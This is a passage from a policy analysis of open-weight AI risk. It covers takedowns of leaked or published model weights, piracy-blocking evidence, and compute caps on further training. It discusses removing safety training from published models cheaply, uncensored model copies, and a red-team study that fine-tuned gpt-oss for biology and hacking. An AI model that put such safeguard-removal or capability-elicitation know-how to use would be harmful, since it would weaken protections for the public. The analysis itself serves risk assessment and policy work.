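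AISI likewise describes the lag of open models behind closed ones, which it estimates at four to seven months, as time to prepare. Companies with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers get an equally good model without effective safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI.

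Four months is enough time to fix a known flaw in a browser and send out the update, but it is very little time for a hospital that depends on old equipment its manufacturer no longer supports, or for a town council that must put every contract out to tender. The lag is also estimated afterwards, so defenders don't know at the start how long it will last. Those without access to the best closed models may get no head start at all.

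For weights that are already public, this buffer has run out. Anyone with the right hardware has been able to use all of K3's capabilities since July 2026. The only time left to prepare is the period before many more people can afford to run it well. Attack attempts are already cheap when someone else supplies the hardware. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one attempt to attack its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. DeepSeek's model was cheap partly because it was weaker, but an attacker can afford many failures at that price.

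Without a treaty that stops the training of stronger models, defenders must prepare for a new level of ability every few months. If such a treaty held, the best published model would improve only slowly, through permitted training and better ways of using it, and defenders could spend years catching up with a threat that stayed roughly the same. This is a good reason to combine adaptation with limits on training, even though Toner offered adaptation as an alternative to controlling the spread of AI.

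Some of the safeguards that researchers are developing for open models wouldn't help with models already released. Özcan and colleagues describe methods that make a model's safety training harder to remove, encrypt its weights or erase dangerous knowledge from it. All are at an early stage, and a developer must apply them before release. People who already have K3 have no reason to replace it with a safer version. For existing models, the study's more relevant advice is to prepare institutions and make sure public services can afford tools that scan downloaded models for hidden threats.

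Leaving the copies alone also helps defenders. AISI uses open weights in some of its safety research, and notes that an organisation can run such a model privately without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it. A hospital could use K3 to examine its software without sending anything to an outside company.

The cost of adaptation falls mostly on people who had no part in releasing the model. When a school buys a new security system, for example, Moonshot doesn't pay for it. Rich countries and large companies can protect themselves sooner, so attackers may turn to poorer countries and smaller organizations. A treaty could create a fund for poorer members, financed by the states whose companies published the models, but those states would probably resist paying for releases that were lawful at the time.

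### Harms that favour the attacker

Scher and colleagues doubt that society can adapt to everything, because attacking with some technologies takes few resources while defending against them is impractically difficult, however long people prepare. They give biological weapons as a possible example. A pathogen has to infect only a few people to begin spreading, while defenders may have to detect it, then develop a vaccine and distribute that worldwide.

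They add that defence can be too slow even where it would eventually succeed. Engineers may one day secure all critical computer systems, but models will probably be able to attack those systems before that work is finished. AISI's figures make this worry more concrete, since few countries could replace the weak parts of their infrastructure within seven months.

The biological argument depends on how much published models can help someone create a biological threat, which AISI's hacking results don't show. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with, but refusal rates don't measure how much a model can help. Özcan and colleagues describe expert reports by the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND, which both concluded that the AI systems of the time could not create a biological threat without substantial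 human expertise. RAND was much more worried about how quickly this was changing. Both reports came out by mid-2025, so neither is a reliable guide to K3 or its successors.

If a published model did give an amateur that expertise, Scher and colleagues' objection would be a strong one against relying on adaptation, and almost as strong against relying on hardware controls. A person planning a biological attack might need only a few long conversations with the model, which a small private server could handle, and inspectors would have no reason to visit. The objection therefore best supports preventing such a model from being published.

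Governments could still control the physical steps needed to misuse a model that is already public. Companies that make DNA to order can check each sequence against a list of dangerous pathogens and refuse suspicious customers. This works regardless of which model gave the advice, and nobody has to find the copies of the model. But every supplier must take part, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't check. Laboratory machines that print DNA would also need similar checks built in.

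## Whether takedowns reduce access once copies have spread

Screening DNA orders and repairing software make sense even if everyone keeps access to old models, but supporters of a hosting ban hope that many people would give up on a model once the large sites stopped offering it. Since 2022, several well-known models have disappeared from the sites that first offered them, after people had already copied them. Copyright owners have spent much longer trying to make pirated films harder to reach, and economists have measured the results. Neither record fully tests a treaty, because no removal of a model so far has bound every site at once.

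### GPT-4chan and LLaMA

In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher published GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on posts from the politics board of 4chan, a forum notorious for racist abuse. At first, Hugging Face left the weights up and disabled only the widget that let visitors try the model on its page. In a statement quoted by the AI Incident Database, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company did not want to make the model easier to use.

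Critics wanted Hugging Face to do more. João Gui, a researcher at the AI company Cohere, argued that it should remove the weights before they did more harm, since people had already downloaded the model over a thousand times, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Hugging Face then blocked all downloads. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, The Gradient reports, and several had posted copies elsewhere and shared links to them on social media.

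Gui assumes that harm grows with each new user, which is reasonable for a model that mainly produces abuse. Blocking the page probably prevented some downloads, though nobody knows how many.

LLaMA, a language model from Meta, spread more widely. On 24 February 2023, Meta offered it to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, and users promptly put them on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a contemporary news summary. Meta began sending takedown requests, and Vice reported that Delangue had publicly posted a notice about one.

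Meta (2023) sent a takedown notice on 20 March to GitHub, a site where programmers share code and often make linked copies of each other's projects, called forks. If a project has more than 100 forks and the complainant says that most of them infringe in the same way, GitHub can apply one notice to all of them. It did so here, processing the notice against 403 projects. Meta's complaint covered help with downloading as well as hosting, so some of the 403 may have contained only code or instructions.

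A treaty could use the same procedure, but the procedure depends on GitHub's record of which project came from which, and that record doesn't link a copy someone uploads separately to the original. The requests also did not stop file sharing between users, and CyberScoop found the model easy to download by torrent soon after the leak.

It is hard to say how well Meta's takedown requests would have worked over several years, because in July 2023 the company released the weights of a better model, Llama 2, and few people then had a reason to look for the leaked LLaMA weights. By then, programmers had already built tools for LLaMA. One of them, llama.cpp, began in March 2023 as a way to run LLaMA on a laptop, and people now use it to run compressed copies of Kimi K3.

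### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The company Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, on Hugging Face in October 2022. This case is the closest of these to the treaty problem, because the page stayed up for almost two years before it disappeared.

There had been an earlier attempt to remove the model. In *Report : Legal issue(s)*, a public discussion of a takedown request, Hugging Face flagged a possible rights dispute between Runway and another developer, Stability AI. Hugging Face said it was waiting for a formal legal request, and the model stayed online. A treaty with an official list would prevent this kind of hesitation because the host would not have to judge who was right.

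The page went down in August 2024, when Runway seems to have deleted it along with its other models. AI safety experts writing in IEEE Spectrum had been asking companies why they hosted a model whose training data may have included images of real child sexual abuse. They called the removal a major triumph and thought their questions had prompted it.

Software that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*, the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai told others to use a different copy, and a great many did. Hugging Face's counter showed 3.77 million downloads for a single re-upload in April 2025 and 2.36 million for the same copy by November. The number fell, so it must count recent downloads rather than a running total.

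Many of these downloads will have come from automated programs, and the decline may have more to do with newer image models than with the removal. Still, a copy had millions of recent downloads eight months later, so the model remained in heavy use. The new page had a recognisable name and the host allowed it, so most users only had to change one line in a program.

### The Civitai ban

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced in May 2025 that it would ban models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people. Payment processors had pressured the company because people used many of these models to make sexual images without the subject's consent. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of these models.

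Volunteers had started to organise before the announcement, when Civitai first hinted at a change, and the company then gave uploaders a short notice period. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later checked the researchers' list of deleted models against Hugging Face and found more than 5,000 of them there.

That is at most about a tenth of the deleted models. The share that survived is probably higher, since the volunteers were still adding models and other people may have kept private copies. The volunteers may also have saved the most popular models first. Even so, the ban seems to have made a large number of models much harder to get, including many models of little-known people, which few strangers would bother to archive.

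The surviving copies were also harder to find. Their uploaders gave them generic names, so searching Hugging Face for the person's name did not turn them up. This matters for the victims, because the harm grows with the number of people who make such images, and many of those people act on a passing impulse.

Hugging Face had no rule expressly banning models of real people, so Civitai's ban tested what happens when one site acts and a larger one does not. Hugging Face does sometimes remove such models on its own judgement. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company took down several models that imitated Xi but left up models that did essentially the same with President Biden.

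### Removals in 2026

A hub can act quickly when it agrees with a complaint. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do (2026)*, a paper on detecting malicious model files, describes four pieces of real malware that its researchers found in models and reported to Hugging Face. Hugging Face removed one of these models, which contained code to give an outsider control of the user's computer, within two days. But removing malware is uncontroversial, and the paper doesn't track any copies of the models.

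No published study appears to have tracked deleted models from one hub to another. The closest is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of models deliberately stripped of their safety training. It covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and counts 3,471 such models on Hugging Face, along with 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies for each original.

The number of compressed copies per model varies widely around this average. One producer's 192 models account for roughly 1,800 of the copies, an average of more than nine each. The other models average about 1.9, and an obscure model may have none. All the counts are approximate because an AI classifier sorted the pages without human checks.

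10a Labs conclude that removing an original does little to reduce supply, because the copies are in other people's accounts. They found that three accounts had made 52 per cent of the compressed copies. One of these, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the survey. 10a Labs write that its files survive as further copies elsewhere. This is plausible, but they did not trace those copies.

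The survey's data may even support a hub takedown in one respect. All 8,164 copies were on Hugging Face, so one company could have deleted them all, however many accounts held them. The models might still have survived on other sites or private disks, which the survey didn't cover.

10a Labs also looked at 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended uncensored models. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The acceleration came before the number of uncensored models surged, and coincided with the spread of software that installs a model with one command. Developers apparently responded more to convenience than to the number of models available. This somewhat supports the idea that making a model inconvenient to get would reduce its use.

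### Blocking one piracy site or many

Copyright enforcement offers better measurements. British courts ordered the six largest internet providers, which had 98 per cent of the market, to block piracy sites in three waves. The first, in May 2012, covered only The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site. The second covered 19 sites in November 2013, and the third covered another 53 in November 2014. The pirated films stayed online, and anyone could get round the blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

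Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, used records from a company that tracks the browsing of paid volunteers. For the 2014 wave they had 24,620 people over seven months. The blocks applied to everyone, so there was no untouched group to compare them with. Instead the researchers compared people who had often visited the blocked sites with people who rarely or never had. In simplified form, their model is

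log E(V) = a + b × After + c × After × T,

where E(V) is the expected number of monthly visits someone makes to, say, legal streaming sites. After is 0 before the blocks and 1 afterwards, and T is the person's earlier monthly visits to the blocked sites. The term b captures changes that affect everybody, such as the growth of Netflix, and c captures the effect of the blocks.

For legal sites in 2014, c was 0.0104, so someone who had visited the blocked sites ten times a month made about 11 per cent more visits to legal sites than they would have without the blocks (e^0.104 ≈ 1.11). The average increase across all affected users was 7 per cent, or 12 per cent when the researchers included only people they had observed in all seven months.

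Because the starting number was small, these percentages amount to one additional viewing session every four to six months for each affected person. The direct effect, an 88 per cent fall in visits to the blocked sites, was much larger.

By contrast, when only The Pirate Bay was blocked, visits to it fell by 80 to 95 per cent, but its users went to other torrent sites and used VPNs more, and legal viewing showed no lasting increase. Among the heaviest users, average monthly visits to The Pirate Bay dropped from 231 to 12, while visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103.

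Danaher and colleagues think that blocking several sites at once worked better because people had to find and learn to use an unfamiliar site. In 2013 visits fell at unblocked sites that store films but not at unblocked torrent sites. Some of the blocked sites had been directories of links to stored films, and losing them would make those films harder to find without affecting torrents. The researchers also considered whether a big wave of blocks had frightened people, but fear of the law should have reduced visits to both kinds of site.

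The method is less reliable for unblocked piracy sites. Heavy users were already making slightly fewer visits to these sites before the 2014 blocks, so the researchers make no claim about the size of the fall. People selected because they were unusually active for three months also tend to be less active in the next three, with or without court-ordered blocks. The estimate for legal sites is more trustworthy because heavy and light users' visits to those sites had followed similar trends before the blocks.

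### Later results from India and Brazil

In November 2015 Brazilian police shut down MegafilmesHD, a streaming directory with about 60 million visits a month. In *From Bootleg to Binge*, Danaher, Hersh and Smith (2025) followed 2,557 internet users for three months before and three months after the shutdown. Affected users made 20 per cent more visits to other pirate streaming sites, but also 6 per cent more visits to Netflix. So closing one site can have some effect if it was unusually convenient, as this one was for people who wanted films in Portuguese.

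Men, city dwellers and professionals were more likely to find another pirate site, while students and unemployed people were the least likely to turn to Netflix. Price probably explains part of this, although the study couldn't establish the reason.

In 2024 Danaher and co-authors also repeated the British analysis for larger waves of blocking, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*. Their paper has not been peer reviewed. The table shows its results beside the earlier ones.

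| Action | Visits to other pirate sites | Visits to legal services |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2012: 1 site blocked | Rose for torrent sites | No lasting change |
| Britain, 2013: 19 sites blocked | Fell for sites storing films, no fall for torrents | Up 8% |
| Britain, 2014: 53 sites blocked | Fell | Up 7–12% |
| Brazil, 2015: 1 site shut down | Up 20% for streaming sites | Up 6% (Netflix) |
| India, 2019: 380 sites blocked | No significant rise | Up 8.1% |
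| India, 2020: 173 sites blocked | No significant rise | Up 3.1% |
| Brazil, 2021: 174 sites blocked | Rose | Up 5.2% |

Blocking more sites does not reliably have a larger effect, and piracy can move to other sites even after a big wave of blocks. Most of these studies also follow people for only a few months. Danaher told TorrentFreak that tracking companies struggle to keep the same users for longer. An Italian study of more than two dozen sites found that people went back to piracy after a while. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* describes separate research in which some households gave up piracy, others learned to evade the blocks and legal services gained nothing. A treaty meant to last for decades can't rely much on an effect measured over three months.

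The research centre behind the Danaher studies receives money from the Motion Picture Association, the main lobby for site blocking, recently about a million dollars a year. The researchers say they work independently, and their finding that the 2012 block failed is not one the film studios would have wanted. Still, more replications by researchers without this funding would be reassuring.

### Where models differ from films

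The comparison holds best for search and convenience. People looking for a model, like people looking for a film, use a familiar site, trust that the file is safe and want to get it quickly. If every large hub dropped K3 on the same day, the result would probably resemble the British waves of site blocking in 2013 and 2014 more than the blocking of The Pirate Bay.

However, film pirates come back every week for something new, so a block inconveniences them repeatedly, whereas a person who wants K3 needs to download it only once. Everyone who already has it can ignore the takedown, and the piracy studies don't cover people in that position.

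K3 would also be easier to replace than the collection of a large pirate site. Danaher and colleagues distinguish between blocking a site and removing its files. The shutdown of Megaupload in 2012 removed more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material, and revenue from digital films then rose by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent. Deleting K3 from a hub also removes files, which may make it look more effective than blocking. But Megaupload was hard to replace because its collection was as large as some 16,000 full copies of K3, while restoring K3 takes only one copy.

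K3's size helps enforcers a little. It takes up 1,560 gigabytes, compared with about 130 for the largest LLaMA model in its usual format and only a few for Stable Diffusion. A volunteer who served the full K3 to a thousand people from one server would have to upload 1.56 petabytes. But torrents spread that load, and the compressed versions are much smaller, so the size mostly hinders people who want the model at full quality.

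The most important difference is in how harm depends on the number of users. A film studio gains from each person who stops pirating, even if millions continue. The same is true of fraud or abusive images, where halving the number of users might roughly halve the harm. A catastrophic attack might need only one. Suppose n people would use a model for such an attack, and after a takedown each has an independent chance q of getting it. The probability that at least one of them gets it is

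P = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

With 20 such people and a takedown that halves access (q = 0.5), P is 99.9999 per cent. If only one in ten would succeed in finding the model, P is still 88 per cent. It falls to 18 per cent if the figure is one in a hundred, but none of the removals so far suggests that a takedown could achieve that. (Having the model is not the same as carrying out the attack, and people who share files with each other would not have independent chances.)

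The case for takedowns looks stronger if very few people have such plans. With only one would-be attacker, for example, halving access halves the risk. But nobody knows how many such people there are.

### Casual users

A takedown by all the large hubs at once would probably reduce access a good deal for people who want a model out of curiosity, for homework or for a hobby. The evidence is indirect, but the piracy studies and 10a Labs' data on software projects both suggest that small inconveniences change what people do. The effect would be larger if users had a lawful model that was nearly as good. The lawful alternative to K3 could be free, whereas pirates who switched to Netflix had to start paying.

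A takedown at one hub, or of one page, would reduce access much less. After Runway's page disappeared, people could keep using Stable Diffusion with almost no effort because an openly labelled copy remained. A hub would therefore have to keep looking for new uploads, possibly for years.

Most people who might misuse a model on impulse are casual users. A takedown is useful against this group, as the Civitai case suggests, even though it leaves thousands of copies in circulation.

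### Companies

No study measures what companies do after a takedown, so conclusions about their behavior rest on their incentives and a few examples. A company that already has K3 would stop using it only if the law also forbade use or possession, or if its customers, insurers or payment processors objected. Civitai, for example, changed its rules because of payment processors, without a court order.

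Not every company would stop out of caution. According to 10a Labs, Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored model from a hobbyist developer and sells access to such models. Hobbyists repackaged that model 73 times. Ordinary businesses therefore draw on the same supply of copies as the quarter of surveyed projects that 10a Labs classed as explicitly malicious.

A ban on selling access to K3 would probably work on most companies, because a firm like Venice.ai has to advertise and is therefore easy to find. A takedown alone would hinder new companies most, because they would have no old copy to use. It would protect companies that already have copies from new competitors without doing much to reduce commercial use.

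### Determined groups and states

A takedown would make almost no difference to a well-organised criminal group or to a government that wanted K3, and such a government probably has a copy already. In the GPT-4chan, LLaMA and Civitai cases, volunteers with no money at stake kept copies in circulation, and in the Civitai case they prepared before the ban began. A group with a serious purpose would very likely keep copies available at least as well.

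People with dangerous intentions but little skill fall between these groups and casual users. The best security argument for a takedown is that they might not find a copy, or might attract attention by asking for help. The argument is much weaker for models that run on an ordinary laptop, because many more people will already have saved them.

Removing weights quickly does more to limit determined users' access than removing them thoroughly later. Hugging Face took up to two days to remove the malware, even though nobody disputed that it should come down. K3 had spread to other accounts within two days of its release.

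## How much further training can add to a published model

People who still have a copy of a model after a takedown can keep training it. Capping that training relies on the assumption that large improvements take a lot of computing, which is truer of some improvements than others. Training can change how a model behaves, for example by making it more willing to discuss politics. It can also teach the model a narrow skill, such as answering medical questions, or make it better at nearly everything. Some of these changes can take less than a thousandth as much computing as others.

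### The cost of an ordinary fine-tune

The usual estimate for training is six operations per weight per token, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust its weights. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, counts compute the same way.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on 7.5 million tokens, about as much text as sixty novels. This takes

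6 × (7 × 10^10) × (7.5 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^18 FLOP.

MIRI's cap of 10^23 FLOP is about 32,000 times larger than the compute used for this training. At the speed its drafters assume, 16 H100s would complete the training in a little over three minutes.

The estimate counts only the weights that a model uses for each token, so the cap allows more training tokens for models that use a small share of their weights at a time. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion weights but uses only 17 billion per token, so a developer could train it on almost a trillion tokens before reaching the cap, compared with about 240 billion for the 70-billion-weight model.

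One team has already done something similar. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a phase of continued pre-training on 974 billion tokens, which took about 25,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H200s. Even if the chips had run at their full 16-bit speed throughout, the phase would have used just under 9 × 10^22 FLOP, so MIRI's draft would have allowed it with the inspectors' approval.

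Reinforcement learning takes more computation per token. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts ten operations per weight per token: two to write the attempt, two to compare it with a reference copy of the model, and six to adjust the weights. Without the reference copy, the total is eight. At ten operations, a 70-billion-weight model would reach the cap after about 143 billion tokens, or about 14 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each.

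A treaty would have to state which of these operations count toward the cap. If inspectors counted only the six that adjust the weights, developers could do two-thirds more reinforcement learning than if all of them counted. The model that scores the attempts also uses computing power, even though it isn't being trained.

### Which recent runs would exceed the cap

Many specialised projects use far less than 10^23 FLOP. *RSIMed* (2026) describes a medical model with 27 billion weights that trained for 222 hours on four of Nvidia's B200 chips. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that a whole post-training stage took 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP. Training the entire model, including pre-training, took 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which would also have fitted under the cap.

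Research on reinforcement learning methods can use more compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a set of experiments that each trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics for 16,000 GPU-hours. If the chips were as fast as B200s and ran at 35 per cent of their top speed, each experiment used about 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The researchers used the first 8,000 hours to predict the results of the rest. Under a treaty, a developer could use a lawful run in the same way to estimate how much an unlawful run would improve a model.

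Some well-known runs reach or exceed the cap. DeepSeek made R1 by training its V3 model to reason at length before answering. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* gives about 6 × 10^23 FLOP for R1, a figure that fits the reasoning stage rather than the whole model. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts that stage at about 20 per cent of the cost of V3's pre-training. It also estimates that the reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, an open-weight model from Nvidia, took 140,000 H100-hours, or around 10^23 FLOP.

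The most detailed figures come from Thomson Reuters, the news and legal information company. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company turned two of Alibaba's published Qwen models into its own Thomson models. It combined continued pre-training, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and two stages of reinforcement learning.

| Training | FLOP | Compared with the cap | Source |
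|---|---|---|---|
| RSIMed-27B | 2.75 × 10^20 | 1/360 | *RSIMed* |
| EngGPT2, all post-training | 3.6 × 10^20 | 1/280 | *EngGPT2* |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, reinforcement learning | About 10^23 | About equal | Epoch AI |
| Thomson-1.0-Small, all stages | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1.6 times | Chen and colleagues |
| Thomson-1.0-Large, all stages | 4.6 × 10^23 | 4.6 times | Chen and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning stage | About 6 × 10^23 | 6 times | The Decoder |

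DeepSeek-R1 and the large Thomson model are clearly over the cap. Whether the two in the middle are over depends on how inspectors count compute. Chips rarely run at full speed during reinforcement learning, because much of the time is spent generating the model's attempts. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* assumes they reach between 5 and 20 per cent of full speed. On that assumption, Llama-Nemotron's 140,000 chip-hours amount to between 2.5 × 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, so an inspector who knew only the chip-hours could not tell whether the run had broken the cap.

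The small Thomson model has the same problem. Chen and colleagues measured how busy the chips were at each stage. If they had assumed 30 per cent throughout, the total would have been about 8.6 × 10^22, which is under the cap.

The small model's training also shows how a developer could split training into separate runs. None of its four stages exceeded the cap of 10^23 FLOP, and the largest used 8.3 × 10^22. Because MIRI's draft limits each run, Thomson Reuters could argue that it had carried out four lawful runs, though three would have needed approval. That argument would be weaker for the large model, because two of its stages each exceeded the cap.

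### Changing how a model behaves

Before the main training, the company changed how the larger Qwen model handled political and cultural questions. The resulting model, Snowdon-1.0-Large, scored 85.3 on a test of political neutrality, compared with 51.5 for the original. The change took 5.1 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 210 chip-hours, which is one two-hundredth of the cap and far below the reporting threshold.

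The purpose here was respectable, since a news company has good reason to keep another country's political slant out of its software. But people can also remove the safeguards on open weights, using much less computing than any workable cap would allow. Further training can also weaken safety by accident. In adversarial safety tests, the original Qwen model scored 95.9 and Snowdon scored 78.8, although later training brought Snowdon's score back to 93.4.

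A training cap therefore offers almost no protection against changed behaviour. Lowering it wouldn't help much, because the draft would let an owner keep the equivalent of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. That is about the computing speed of seven B200s, which could have done Snowdon's 210 chip-hours in 30 hours.

### Teaching a model a dangerous skill

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how much further training could increase the model's most dangerous skills. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled attacker who could spend, for example, a seven-figure dollar sum on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software to make one version of gpt-oss as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

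The biology version trained with a web browser and specialist material. It improved substantially on several tests, but it beat o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on only one of OpenAI's own tests, by one point. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It scored roughly three to five points more than a version of DeepSeek-R1 that could also browse the web. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

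Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to the browser and to the model no longer refusing to answer. Much of the apparent new skill therefore came from a better tool and changed behaviour, and neither needs anything like 10^23 FLOP.

The hacking version practised on 264 puzzles from security competitions. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. Neither it nor o3 completed anything on five simulated networks without hints. The hacking version wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up early on promising approaches. More hacking practice didn't correct these habits, which would have held it back in any long task.

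The study gives this attacker's budget in dollars rather than FLOP, so it is unclear whether the attacker would have broken MIRI's cap. Epoch AI assumes that a chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At those prices, and with Epoch's estimate of how busy chips are during reinforcement learning, a million dollars would buy about 6 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP. If OpenAI spent close to a million dollars, it may have gone well over the cap and still improved the model's hacking ability very little.

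OpenAI had an interest in this result, since it wanted to release the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the company's "High" level of danger in either field. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses, including small training sets and simple tools. They also didn't give rival open models the same training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do.

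The findings are also a poor guide to how much further training could add to Kimi K3. Gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because it handled long tasks badly, whereas K3 has completed a 32-step simulated attack without any extra training. The same training might add more to a model that can sustain long tasks. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could gradually reach dangerous levels even if no single release added much.

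### Knowledge that a model never had

If a developer leaves dangerous material out of the original training data, later trainers have to supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how hard that is. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of data. For some models, they first removed documents that mentioned topics related to biological threats. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training set, and filtering used less than 1 per cent of the total training compute.

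The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests but much worse on questions about the biology filtered out of their training data. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps, but the models still did poorly. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training.

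This is an encouraging result, but the attack was small compared with what a treaty would allow. It took about

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3.05 × 10^8) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP,

or one part in 8,000 of MIRI's cap. Under the cap, someone could train the same model on 2.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as it saw in its original training. That would amount to teaching it again from the beginning. For small models, then, the cap adds nothing to the protection from filtering. It could add more for a very large one, because each token of retraining costs more.

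Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI had roughly halved the share of some biology material in gpt-oss's training data, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect. Even the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions when given the relevant passage, and none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood retraining combined with supplied text. The tests also measured factual knowledge, using multiple-choice and similar questions, and did not measure whether someone could carry out an attack.

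Filtering comes too late for K3 and other models that are already public. A treaty could require it for new models, which would make them harder to retrain if they were later leaked or published.

That leaves the cap as the only limit on teaching published models new skills, and it is a weak one. RSIMed's four B200s are about as fast as nine H100s, so the draft would not require them to be in a monitored facility. A team with the same equipment could train a published model for a harmful specialty instead of medicine. A cap low enough to forbid this would also forbid the medical model, and inspectors would have no practical way to find either. The cap can stop only the attempts to teach a narrow skill that use the most compute, such as a long reinforcement-learning run on a large model.

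### Raising general ability

DeepSeek-R1 is the best evidence that a cap on further training matters. DeepSeek produced it by putting DeepSeek-V3 through a reasoning stage, and Epoch AI reports that its test scores were very similar to those of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. If V3 had counted as an old model under MIRI's draft, DeepSeek could have used only a sixth of the computing power it did for this stage.

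A sixth of the compute used for R1's reasoning stage may still have been enough to improve a model substantially. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1, and its published results show scores on a mathematics test rising steadily as compute multiplies. A sixfold cut is smaller than the tenfold increase between those two models. Developers may also have made post-training more efficient since R1 appeared in January 2025. If post-training had become three times as efficient each year, which nobody has established, R1's reasoning stage would have fitted under the cap by about the autumn of 2026.

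Thomson-1.0-Large is a more recent test. Thomson Reuters built it from Qwen3.5-397B, which could already reason when the company downloaded it. Chen and colleagues claim that further training made up for as much as seven months of progress at the richest AI companies. Their final run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in chip time, but they estimate that the whole programme cost about $40 million, including staff and reusable research.

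The average score over 24 tests rose from 73.0 to 78.5. About half of that rise came from two tests, political neutrality and working with long documents. Most of the improvement on both had already appeared in Snowdon, after training that used 0.5% of the cap. On long documents, for instance, Qwen scored 53.0, Snowdon 74.6 and the finished Thomson model 75.3. Such a large gain from so little training suggests that the original model already had the ability, but something in its behaviour kept it from using that ability.

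The expensive part of the training mainly improved the model's performance in the company's specialties. The table shows the averages in three fields and the result for coding, one of the general tests.

| Tests | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon-1.0-Large | Thomson-1.0-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Tax | 81.9 | 79.3 | 85.1 |
| General | 73.5 | 75.3 | 76.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |

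Between Snowdon and Thomson, the company used more than four times the capped amount and raised the general average by 1.4 points. Similarly, the smaller Thomson model's general average rose from 71.1 to 71.7 over the whole process, and its coding score fell.

The company took these measurements itself, partly on tests it designed. It also chose training material for lawyers, tax advisers and journalists, so the result doesn't show how much general ability the same compute could have added. A developer who cared most about programming or AI research would have trained on those instead. Still, the result suggests that a model that has already had a lot of reinforcement learning is harder to improve across the board than DeepSeek-V3 was in 2025. Wallace and colleagues expected only targeted improvements from gpt-oss for the same reason.

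The cap is therefore most useful against someone who has a strong base model with little post-training, and it would work better there than most alternatives. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for treaties or for verifying them, and only MIRI's gives a number for post-training. Three others set a numerical limit only on total training, at 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP, and one of these would also regulate post-training without giving a figure. If those limits applied separately to each new run, they would allow every run in the first table above.

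The cap would also be easier to enforce here than on training that adds narrow skills. Thomson Reuters had up to 368 B200s, which are about as fast as 840 H100s, and the draft would have required it to declare them. Training the large model on only 16 H100s would have taken about eleven months, even at the optimistic speed the drafters assume.

### Improvements that need no training

People can also get more out of a model without changing its weights, by writing better instructions, connecting it to a search engine, or letting it work on a problem for longer. Scher and colleagues leave prompting unrestricted, and no cap on training could cover any of these methods.

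Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure such gains when language models were much simpler. They asked how much more training compute a model would have needed to improve by the same amount. If C is the compute that trained the original model and C′ is what an unimproved model would need to match the improved one, the gain is

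C′ / C.

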